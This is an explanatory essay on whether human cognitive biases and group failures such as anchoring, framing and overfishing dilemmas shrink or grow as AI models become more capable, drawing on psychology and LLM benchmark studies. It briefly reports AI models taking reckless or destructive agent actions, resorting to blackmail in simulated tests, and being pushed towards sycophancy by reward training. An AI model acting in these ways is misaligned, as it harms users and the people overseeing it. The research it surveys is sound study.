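# Whether Human Failures of Thought and Cooperation Shrink or Grow as AI Becomes More Capable

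## The question and four reasons a human failure might appear in a machine

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement or choice caused by something irrelevant. Psychologists have described dozens of these biases in people since the 1970s. Groups can also fail, when people who each act sensibly produce a result that none of them wants. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make estimates, give advice and act for their users, often alongside other AI systems, so the same failures could appear in them. The question is whether they do, and whether each failure shrinks, persists, grows or changes form as the systems become more capable.

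Anchoring is the standard example of an individual failure. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 when it landed on 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A person's own unfinished calculation can also act as the anchor. Students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw it written as 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw it written from 1 upwards.

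As an example of a group failure, suppose ten crews fish one lake. Each crew keeps all of any extra catch, but all ten share the damage to next year's stock. Each therefore has a reason to take more, and if they all do, the stock collapses. In a social dilemma like this one, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The stock can collapse without any crew misjudging anything, which suggests that better reasoning might cure anchoring without preventing overfishing.

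### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a very large body of text. They run the network over the text and adjust the parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually comes next. The text is far more than any person could read. GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion fragments, which Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, compares to the output of someone talking without pause since the earliest pharaohs. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may follow a question with more questions.

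Instruction tuning trains the base model to follow requests, using examples of requests with good responses and often human ratings as well. For the ratings, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reasoning model goes through a further stage, in which it learns to write out its working at length before it answers. In this stage, the reward can come from a program that checks the result, such as a set of tests for computer code, with no human opinion involved.

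An AI agent is a model connected to tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new text. This loop repeats until the task is finished, sometimes for hours and with nobody watching.

### What counts as more capable, and what counts as worse

Capability is how well a system performs across many tasks, usually summarised by a composite benchmark score. Scale is a quantity that developers or users increase to make a model more capable, such as parameter count, training or thinking time. Experiments on how capability affects a bias differ in what they compare.

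Some studies compare small and large models from one family, which is informative if the developer trained all of them on the same data. Others compare a developer's new model with its old one, which is the comparison most users care about. But a new generation usually differs in size, data and tuning, and the developer may have trained it to avoid the failure being studied. A third approach uses a single model and varies how much reasoning it writes before answering, which isolates the effect of deliberation. A fourth ranks models from many companies by benchmark score and looks for a correlation with the bias. This includes the widest range of models but provides the least evidence about causes. A bias could easily fall with thinking time and stay flat with parameter count, so the claim that "it goes away in better models" is too vague to test.

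"Worse" also needs care, because a failure can change in how often it occurs, what form it takes and how much harm it does, and these changes can go in different directions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives an example of a change in form. It scores biases from −1 to 1, with positive numbers for the direction expected in people and zero for no systematic effect. For belief bias, in which prior beliefs distort judgements about whether an argument is valid, instruction tuning moved the score from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5-11B and from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo-7B. OLMo ended up with a sizeable bias in the opposite direction to the one expected in people, which a study that counted only human-like errors would have recorded as an improvement.

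The damage an AI system does depends on what people let it do. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that its new Claude Mythos Preview rarely took reckless or destructive actions as an agent, at a uniquely low rate, but that these actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable predecessors. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the safety report published with the model, gives much of the reason. Staff found the model reliable, so they used it more broadly, often with greater access and less frequent human involvement. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called it the best-aligned model the company had released (alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend) but still put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". If a new model fails half as often per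 task and its owners give it five times as many tasks, they get two and a half times as many failures, even without counting any increase in how severe each one is.

### Limits of time, memory and computation

One explanation for why a machine might anchor starts with why people do. Griffiths lists three limits on human thought: people can learn only from the experience of one lifetime, their brains have a fixed capacity to compute, and they cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Because computation is scarce, people rely on shortcuts, which produce errors. The same scarcity has made people very good at deciding where to direct their effort. Griffiths observes that humans therefore disappoint psychologists but impress computer scientists.

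Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this into a method. Resource-rational analysis asks which way of thinking would serve a person best once the cost of thinking itself goes into the balance. Slightly simplified, the best shortcut h* is the one that maximises

E[value of the resulting judgement] − E[cost of the thinking]

over all the shortcuts a human brain can run. The cost covers time and mental resources that the person could have used for something else. People do not work this out on each occasion. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly done it for them.

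Anchoring then looks like a sensible place to stop. Suppose that long thought would lead someone to answer 35, and that each step of thought halves the remaining distance from the starting number. Suppose also that a step is worth taking only if it improves the answer by more than 5 points. Someone who starts at 65 moves to 50, then to 42.5, and stops. Someone who starts at 10 stops at 28.75. The wheel has left them almost 14 points apart. Now let thinking become cheaper, so that a step is worth taking for a gain of a single point. Both people go on for two more steps and end between 3 and 4 points apart. (The model that Lieder and Griffiths describe is richer. It generates adjustments at random and accepts or rejects them by a rule that would, given enough steps, arrive at the ideal statistical answer.)

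If limits are the cause, the failure should fade as the limits lift, and thinking time is the kind of scale that matters most. Machines can have the experience of many lifetimes, more processors when they need them, and exact copies of what another machine has learned. Griffiths expects systems without the human constraints to lack some of the traits those constraints produce in people. He expects the traits to return in systems that do face the constraints, such as a space probe with little power and a slow radio link. By the same logic, a language model that has to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning, is in something like the position of the students who had five seconds at the blackboard.

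The human evidence for this account is mixed. People who repeatedly choose between two uncertain rewards tend to spread their choices in proportion to the odds. Lieder and Griffiths cite findings that, as the theory predicts, people shift towards always picking the better option as the money at stake rises. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which mentally depleted participants adjusted less from the anchor, which also fits the theory, but itself found that the grogginess of being woken at night did not magnify anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's payments did not reduce anchoring, though they should have if anchoring merely saved effort. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* adds that anchoring persists even when people can directly access the information they need for the estimate. Limits probably explain part of human anchoring, and perhaps a larger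 part of some other biases, since biases differ in how closely they are related to intelligence. Extra thought does not always help, because a simple rule applied to the right information can beat a laborious procedure, as Lieder and Griffiths point out.

### Imitation of the human record

A base model predicts human text, which contains human errors. Given a transcript of the wheel-of-fortune experiment that breaks off just before the subject answers, a good model predicts a higher answer if the wheel stopped at 65 than if it stopped at 10. A model that ignored the wheel would predict less accurately, so on this task a more capable model reproduces the bias more faithfully.

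Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, apply the idea to social behaviour. They argue that language models, which learn from laws, contracts, treaties, disputes and everyday talk, acquire the full range of human dealings, including coercion. Their main example is blackmail, which models have resorted to in some simulated tests. They place it at the far end of a continuum that includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts, because it combines the leverage of authority with the price of a market transaction. In their account, training on human feedback makes the polite patterns more prominent but leaves the others in place. If so, we would expect a failure to disappear from ordinary conversation but return in high-stakes situations with few alternatives.

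The paper contains no experiment to test that argument, but Itzhak and colleagues ran one on cognitive biases. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their instruction data. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned on two common datasets showed the same pattern.

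This result does not prove imitation. OLMo and T5 differ in network design as well as training text, so "pretraining" here covers both. The untuned models, the closest to pure imitators, scored near zero on the three biases for which Itzhak and colleagues report scores with and without tuning, and most of the bias appeared after tuning. Their explanation, that pretraining creates a latent bias and tuning brings it out, is plausible but still a hypothesis. The models were also small and well behind the leading systems even in July 2025, and the experiment did not vary capability.

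The human record also includes textbooks on anchoring, worked proofs and editors' corrections, so a model that predicts text very well can imitate a careful author as well as a careless one. Imitation alone does not determine which one a user gets, and the later stages of training strongly influence it.

### Training on human approval

Raters are people, and sometimes they prefer the worse answer. A user states a mistaken belief, one answer agrees, another corrects it, and the rater picks the pleasant one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.) In the most common form of reward model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

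1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. If raters choose the agreeable answer in 73 per cent of comparisons, its score comes out one point higher. In the idealised version of the training that follows, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

(probability in the original model) × e^(β × r)

where β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. Suppose the original model agrees with the mistaken user 30 per cent of the time. With β at 1 the figure becomes 54 per cent, and with β at 2 it is 76 per cent. The raters' lean has stayed the same throughout, and only the pressure has gone up.

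Developers can get a similar effect without further training by drawing several answers from the model and keeping the highest-scoring one. If every agreeable answer outscored every correction, the best of 4 answers would be agreeable 76 per cent of the time, and the best of 16 more than 99 per cent.

The central theorem applies to any detectable behaviour in an answer, not only sycophancy. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exponentially weighted reward among the original model's answers. Raters who rewarded confident tone or anchored estimates would therefore get more of those. A failure is predicted to grow where raters reward it, shrink where they punish it, and change faster the harder developers optimise. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps of this kind were common.

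Two things limit the effect. First, a model that is already nearly certain of the right answer leaves little to amplify. If it agrees with the mistaken user once in a thousand times, a β of 2 raises that only to about seven in a thousand. Greater knowledge could therefore offset stronger optimisation on plain matters of fact, but would do less on matters of taste or advice. Second, the reward may come from a correct test of the answer, such as a proof checker, in which case it doesn't depend on agreeing with the user.

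### The structure of a situation

Suppose an extra catch from the lake is worth £1,000 to the crew that takes it but reduces the value of future catches by £3,000, a loss shared equally among ten crews. The crew that takes it bears £300 of that loss and comes out £700 ahead, while the ten crews together are £2,000 worse off. If all ten take an extra catch, each gains £1,000, loses £300 for each of the ten catches, and ends up £2,000 worse off than if everyone had held back. In general, the trap exists whenever the private gain is smaller than the total harm but larger than one party's share of it.

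Every step in this reasoning is correct. Ten crews that make no errors will still overfish if they care only about their own catch, meet only once and cannot bind one another to an agreement. More thinking time or cleaner training data will not help them. The outcome would change if there were a fine of more than £700, a single owner for the lake or an agreement the crews could enforce, or if the crews valued each other's income.

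Sornette and colleagues see the same pattern in arms races, financial crises and the erosion of global commons. They argue that when tools become powerful faster than institutions learn to govern them, people settle on strategies that are rational for each of them but destructive for everyone, even if nobody intends harm. Greater capability may make this worse, since a better fishing fleet empties the lake sooner, but it might also make the crews better at devising and enforcing an agreement. The theory does not determine which effect is stronger, so finding out requires experiments with groups of AI agents.

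The causes can overlap in one failure. An agent that overfishes in a simulation may be responding to the payoffs, or it may be continuing a familiar story, since the human record includes many accounts of emptied fisheries. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by changing the payoffs so that restraint earns more than overfishing. If the agent still overfishes, the original payoffs were not the explanation.

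### Whether a human name fits a machine's behaviour

All of this assumes that anchoring in a person and anchoring in a language model are the same sort of thing, and they may not be. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), a study of six open models, found that irrelevant numbers mostly pulled the models' answers in the same direction as people's, by amounts that varied a good deal between models. It cautiously calls these "cognitive-bias-like effects" and treats their link to a model's internal probabilities as an open problem. It also used new questions and number pairs, because the classic experiments may be in a model's training text and the model could be repeating them.

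The mechanism may also differ between people and models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong and give way to it when they are unsure, even if their answer was right. A person may anchor because they stop adjusting too early, while a model may do so because it is unsure enough for any nearby number to sway it. Extra thinking time may therefore affect them differently.

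Sornette and colleagues argue that treating a model's bad behaviour as a psychological disorder is a category error, because the model is reproducing regularities it learned. Even calling human biases errors is contentious. Lieder and Griffiths list several authors who deny that many of the classic biases are irrational.

The test materials partly support that last complaint. One anchoring item that Itzhak and colleagues used asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" before it asks for an allocation. Nothing in the question suggests that the 74 was chosen at random. In ordinary conversation, a colleague who mentions 74 per cent probably has a reason, so it is fair to treat the number as a hint and move towards it. A high score on such an item shows that the number affected the answer, but whether it should have depends on what the number could reasonably have meant.

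## Whether more intelligent people make fewer reasoning errors

People differ in intelligence but share one kind of brain, so they are a natural first test of whether ability removes bias. Psychologists have often measured intelligence and bias in the same people, and whether the more intelligent are less biased depends heavily on which bias is measured.

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included anchoring, framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are worded differently), outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out), the sunk-cost effect and myside bias (weighing evidence in favour of what one already thinks). In a further experiment, however, people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to belief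 bias and to denominator neglect, which leads people to prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10. They were also more likely to pick the better option every time instead of spreading their choices in proportion to the odds, and they did better on a card puzzle in which people tend to check the cards that a rule mentions and overlook one that could refute it.

Whether more intelligent people appear less biased depends partly on the design of the experiment. In a classic framing problem, some participants hear that a programme will save 200 of 600 patients for certain, and others hear that 400 of the 600 will die. More people choose the programme when they hear the first wording. Psychologists call this a between-subjects design because each participant sees only one version, so the bias can be measured only as a difference between the two groups. For many of the best-known biases, this difference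 is no smaller among people with high test scores.

Other tasks give each person an individual score. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) reports a correlation of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and scores on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the better reasoner about 61 per cent of the time. At 0.20 the figure is 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

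Myside bias doesn't show even this weak link with intelligence. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) describe a task in which people listed arguments about an issue. They gave more arguments for their own side than against it, and the lists from more intelligent people were no more balanced.

### Knowing the rule, noticing the need and overriding the first answer

Stanovich and West explain the pattern by arguing that intelligence helps more with some of the steps in avoiding an error than with others. A person must know the relevant rule, notice that the situation calls for it, and then hold back the answer that came to mind first.

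In one reasoning problem, a virus infects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. When asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the virus, people most commonly answer 95 per cent. The correct answer is about 2 per cent, because among 1,000 people the test flags the one real case and about 50 healthy people. Someone who has never learned to take the rarity of the disease into account lacks the rule needed to solve the problem.

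A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The answer is 5p. Stanovich and West note that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong. These students could all do the arithmetic, but they didn't notice that they needed to.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, is one of the errors that more intelligent people tend to avoid. An example is the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Even a reader who knows some logic and suspects a trap has to set aside what they know about roses while checking the argument's form. Doing so takes mental capacity, which intelligence tests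 measure. In a between-subjects framing problem, however, each person sees only one version of the question, so they have no sign that their answer needs correcting and don't use their spare capacity.

Stanovich and West proposed this framework alongside the results it explains, so later work is a better test of it. *The Role of Dispositional Intuitive versus Deliberative Thinking in Classic Heuristics* notes that general ability explains only a modest share of the differences in bias, while scores on puzzles like the bat and ball predict them more consistently. We would roughly expect this if noticing is often the hard part. Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, measured seven biases, including anchoring and overconfidence, and concluded that no single trait of rationality explains them.

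Some recent work ties rationality more closely to intelligence. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports findings that irrational choices may be little more than another sign of lower intelligence. *IQ, genes, and miscalibrated expectations* (2025) links lower IQ to less realistic expectations, and finds the same result when it uses genetic variants to separate the effect of IQ from other influences. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what researchers count as rationality. Puzzles with one right answer resemble intelligence test items far more than measures of people's tendency to favour their own side do.

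### The bias blind spot

Knowing about a bias may not make people look for it in their own thinking. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several biases to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Most people think others are more biased than they are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. The blind spot was larger among participants who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and reflective thinking.

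A larger gap would be fair if those people were less biased, but the size of a person's blind spot generally had little to do with how well they avoided the biases themselves. The New Yorker covered the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid", which misstates its finding. As the LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out, West and colleagues present the blind spot as an exception in a literature where most biases weaken as cognitive ability rises.

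### Does skill with numbers make partisans worse?

A stronger claim is that ability makes some errors worse. The best-known evidence for it comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, who gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented data to interpret. In one version the table reported a trial of a skin cream. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reproduce the numbers:

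| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the skin cream did worse than those who did not: 75 of the 298 users got worse, or 25 per cent, compared with 21 of the 128 non-users, or 16 per cent. Most people conclude that the cream works because far more users improved (223) than got worse (75). Others reach the same conclusion by comparing the 223 users who improved with the 107 non-users who did. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would fail, and across all versions of the problem 59 per cent of the subjects answered incorrectly. Numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a disposition to use them carefully, helped a lot with the skin cream version. Among roughly the top tenth on the numeracy test, 75 per cent answered it correctly.

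Other subjects saw the same four numbers as the results of a study of cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. If the 223 appears under "increase in crime", the table seems at first glance to show that the ban backfired. In fact, crime fell in 25 per cent of the cities with a ban and in 16 per cent of those without. A liberal Democrat dislikes the first impression and so has a reason to look again. If the headings are swapped, the first impression favours the ban but the correct answer doesn't, so the same person has a reason to stop early. A conservative Republican has the opposite incentives.

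The results fit this explanation. Among subjects with low numeracy, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among highly numerate subjects, the gap was 45 points. In the skin cream problem, there was no meaningful partisan gap at either level of numeracy. The 20-point difference between the first two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be much smaller.

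Kahan and colleagues argue that this behaviour makes sense for each person. One voter's mistaken belief about gun laws has no effect on crime, but a voter who holds an opinion their group rejects can lose friends, other people's trust and even work. When everybody reasons like this, the public cannot agree on facts that affect all of them. As with the overfished lake, choices that make sense for each person damage something everyone shares, in this case accurate beliefs.

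Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing the effect. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure in 2017, but a guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand counted one independent team that had reproduced the finding, in Australia, six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. The largest of the earlier attempts was probably Persson, Andersson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), with about 3,000 participants. Stagnaro and colleagues class its result as mixed, while Yu and Opfer call it a failure to replicate.

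Kahan and his co-authors had suggested that small convenience samples might explain the failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was good enough, and registered their analysis in advance. They used the original numbers and five political topics. People were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy raised accuracy by almost the same amount whether the answer suited them or not (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the partisan gap was actually smaller among the more numerate (2 points) than among the less numerate (19 points), although the difference was not statistically significant.

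Yu and Opfer's own experiment, with 1,000 Americans recruited online in 2021, gives the theory a little more support. Numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with their prior opinion about the cream or the gun law, although political identity did not produce this effect. I would not put much weight on this, because the analysis was unplanned. In two of the four versions of the problem, the more numerate participants also did worse overall, which is odd for a test of numerical skill. Showing the figures as shaded lines instead of a table helped more clearly, raising accuracy from 43 to 56 per cent, on political and neutral problems alike.

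The partisan bias itself has held up. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) also found it in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, and it did not depend on numeracy. Numerical skill seems to make people more accurate but leave their bias towards their own side about as large. The pattern may differ for opinions outside the laboratory. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a 2020 survey of 1,267 Americans in which the political divide over the coronavirus was widest among the most able. But more able people may follow the news more closely and know better what their side thinks, which would widen the divide without any misuse of reasoning.

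### Intelligent members and intelligent groups

The intelligence of a group's members only weakly predicted how well the group performed in a study by Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010). They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, a range of joint tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and the researchers called this common factor collective intelligence. Its correlation was 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when no one dominated the conversation.

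Bates and Gupta (2017) found nearly the opposite in three studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and two of the original predictors, turn-taking and the number of women in a group, did not have the expected effect. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that a general factor existed. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and did find a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did.

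The pooled data are stronger evidence than three small studies, though several of the people who pooled them had proposed the idea. The link with member intelligence may also look weak partly because groups differ less in average ability than individuals do, which makes a real effect harder to detect. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points among individuals, but the average IQ of three randomly chosen people has one of less than 9. The members of these groups mostly worked towards a joint result, so the experiments test whether able people coordinate well, but not whether they would take less from a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake.

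### Why people are a weak guide to machines

Intelligence usually correlates less strongly with reasoning skill in a sample whose members are similar in intelligence. Suppose the correlation is 0.35 in the whole population, and the students at one university have only 60 per cent of the population's spread in intelligence. Among those students the correlation would be about 0.22. This is a concern for the studies above. In a passage that a reader quotes beneath lukeprog's *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* (2011), Stanovich and West acknowledge that their participants came from a moderately selective state university. They maintain that intelligence and rationality are still separable after correcting for this.

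However, no correction can extend the data past the most intelligent human. Nobody can touch a ceiling four metres up without a ladder, so height doesn't correlate with touching it among adults, but a giraffe could reach it. Similarly, human data cannot show whether a bias that is equally strong in average and brilliant people would vanish in a system far outside the human range.

Stanovich and West attribute these errors to the basic architecture of human thought, which people share whatever their IQ. Successive language models often differ in more than size, so a bias that is unrelated to ability in people could still change from one model to the next. People also have motives that a model may lack, such as keeping their friends, though a model may still imitate people who have them.

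Some human biases may persist only because a person cannot consider a question afresh. Someone who has read that 400 patients will die cannot go back and answer as if they had read only that 200 will live. A developer can give each wording to a separate copy of the same AI model and compare the answers. This can reveal inconsistencies that human participants cannot notice in a between-subjects experiment, where each person sees only one wording.

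## Biases of judgement and choice across sizes and generations of language models

Psychologists began giving language models the classic experiments on human judgement almost as soon as the models could answer questions. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published results from a set of these tests on GPT-3 in 2023. In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that earlier models had increasingly given the intuitive wrong answers that people give to puzzles like the bat and ball, and that these errors became much rarer in ChatGPT. This suggested that human errors become rarer as models improve. Later, larger experiments support that conclusion for some biases and contradict it for others.

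Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. From each of four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama), they took a large model, a smaller model of the same generation and a large model of the previous generation. For Claude, these were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2. Each model answered every question 100 times.

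Ten of the questions concern beliefs, such as how likely an event is or how much a small sample proves. The other six concern preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble or wait for a larger reward. Unlike a belief, a preference cannot be wrong about the world; it can only conflict with other preferences or with a theory of how a reasonable person chooses.

### One gamble described in two ways

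One of the preference questions comes from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky. In one problem, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure $500. In a second problem, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people choose the gamble. Yet in both problems the sure option leaves the person $1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them $1,000 or $2,000 richer with equal probability.

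Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, assigns a utility u to each level of wealth and recommends the option with the highest average utility. If someone starts with wealth w, preferring the sure option in the first problem means that

u(w + 1,500) > ½ u(w + 1,000) + ½ u(w + 2,000)

Preferring the gamble in the second problem means the same thing with the inequality reversed. No utility function satisfies both, however cautious or daring the person is. (Someone who cares only about the average amount of money is indifferent in both problems and may pick either option, but has no reason to let the word "losing" decide.)

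Kahneman and Tversky explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge gains and losses from where they currently stand, and that each further dollar matters less than the one before. Suppose the felt value of a gain is its square root. A sure $500 is then worth 22.4 and an even chance of $1,000 only 15.8, so the person takes the sure $500. For losses, the sure $500 is worth −22.4 and the even chance of losing $1,000 is worth −15.8, so the person prefers the gamble. The opening gift has no influence because the person already counts it as theirs.

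GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the pair of answers typical of humans in all 100 attempts. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both problems every time. The models could have compared the two problems, since both appeared in one prompt, but they were instructed to treat each as completely separate. The required format also made them state their choice before writing out any reasoning.

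### Preferences and beliefs moved in opposite directions

On the six questions about preferences, the newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten questions about beliefs, the newer and larger models answered less like people and more often correctly. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each gave mostly correct answers to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five.

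Bini and colleagues also estimated average changes across all four families. An answer could be rational, human-like or neither, so the changes in the first two rows of each pair need not add up to zero.

| Change in share of answers, in percentage points | Newer model instead of older | Larger model instead of smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences: rational | −23 | −33 |
| Preferences: human-like | +27 | +22 |
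| Beliefs: rational | +41 | +24 |
| Beliefs: human-like | −33 | −16 |

The 22-point rise in human-like preferences with model size was not statistically significant, although the fall in rational preferences was. Six questions are also a small sample of human preferences, even if each model answers them many times. The comparison by size is loose for the GPT family, where GPT-4o is used as the small model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's parameter count, and the model scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark.

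Two further tasks, closer to real financial decisions, complicate the result. In the first, better beliefs on textbook questions did not carry over to every forecast. The models saw a chart of a random series, in which each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus some noise, and had to forecast the next values. People tend to overestimate that fraction and so expect the latest high or low to last too long. The smaller models did the same, while the larger ones came close to the truth when they forecast one step ahead. But the larger models made the human error at five steps ahead, and also at one step ahead when the prompt described the type of formula behind the series. That description had made no difference to human forecasters.

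The second task showed the models 1,000 share-price charts and asked how much they would invest. People put more money into shares whose best days stand out on the chart. The smaller models tended to put less into such shares, and so did GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though less strongly. Only Claude 3 Opus tended to put more into them, as people do. Bini and colleagues report that the larger models' decisions depended more on this visual prominence than the smaller models' did, and count this as a more human-like preference. Since only one model showed the human tendency, the task gives the claim about preferences little support.

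Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback makes a model's preferences more human-like, while more data and computation help it answer questions about probability correctly. They did not test either idea, but the mathematics of training on human approval would predict roughly this split, because knowledge offsets raters' leanings more on questions of fact than on questions of taste.

### Whether a human-like preference is a failure

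Most people would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture of the two, whichever colour wins. This preference violates expected utility theory because it implies that red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible when every ball is one or the other. All four of the large models showed the same preference in every attempt. However, some decision theorists defend it as a reasonable dislike of unknown odds, and an adviser who shared that dislike would not obviously be a bad one.

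Choosing differently when the same gamble is described in two ways is harder to excuse. Someone whose preference depended strongly enough on the description would pay a small sum to get rid of the gamble when it is described in terms of gains, then another to get it back when it is described in terms of losses, and would end up with the same gamble and less money. A financial adviser should respect a client's appetite for risk, but should not change the advice because the client describes a portfolio by what it has lost since its peak instead of what it has gained since purchase.

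Whether a human-like answer is a fault also depends on the model's purpose. Some social scientists use language models as stand-ins for human subjects and want the human answer, but that answer could harm a user who wants help avoiding common mistakes. Human-like preferences varied between models. One question tests whether impatience is consistent over time. People often choose a smaller reward today over a larger one tomorrow, then reverse their choice when both rewards are a year further off. GPT-4 never showed this pattern, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always did. Models of similar capability can therefore have opposite preferences, which suggests that training choices are at least part of the cause.

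### What model size does

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested far more models on fewer biases. They wrote 220 scenarios to test for eight biases, filled each with 25 sets of details, and phrased every version at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They collected about 2.8 million answers from 45 models, some of them run at several randomness settings. A model's score depends on the share of its answers that fit the bias.

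The paper describes its headline figure for size, 39.5 per cent, in two ways. According to the abstract, models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", which would be the share of comparisons in which the larger model did better. According to the conclusion, they reduce it "by up to 39.5%", which would be the size of an improvement. The paper shows no calculation for either, but the number seems to be the gap between the most and least susceptible models. On average, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave biased answers 57.3 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini did so 17.8 per cent of the time, a difference of exactly 39.5 percentage points.

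If that is the origin, the figure is the gap between a tiny model and a reasoning model whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The two differ in much besides size, so the figure does not measure the effect of passing 32 billion parameters. Comparing models within one family is fairer. Knipper and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the table gives the percentage of biased answers for six of them.

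| Parameters (billions) | All eight biases | Availability | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57 | 36 | 70 | 57 |
| 3 | 41 | 32 | 65 | 50 |
| 7 | 39 | 20 | 64 | 53 |
| 14 | 34 | 7 | 64 | 61 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| 72 | 31 | 2 | 44 | 60 |

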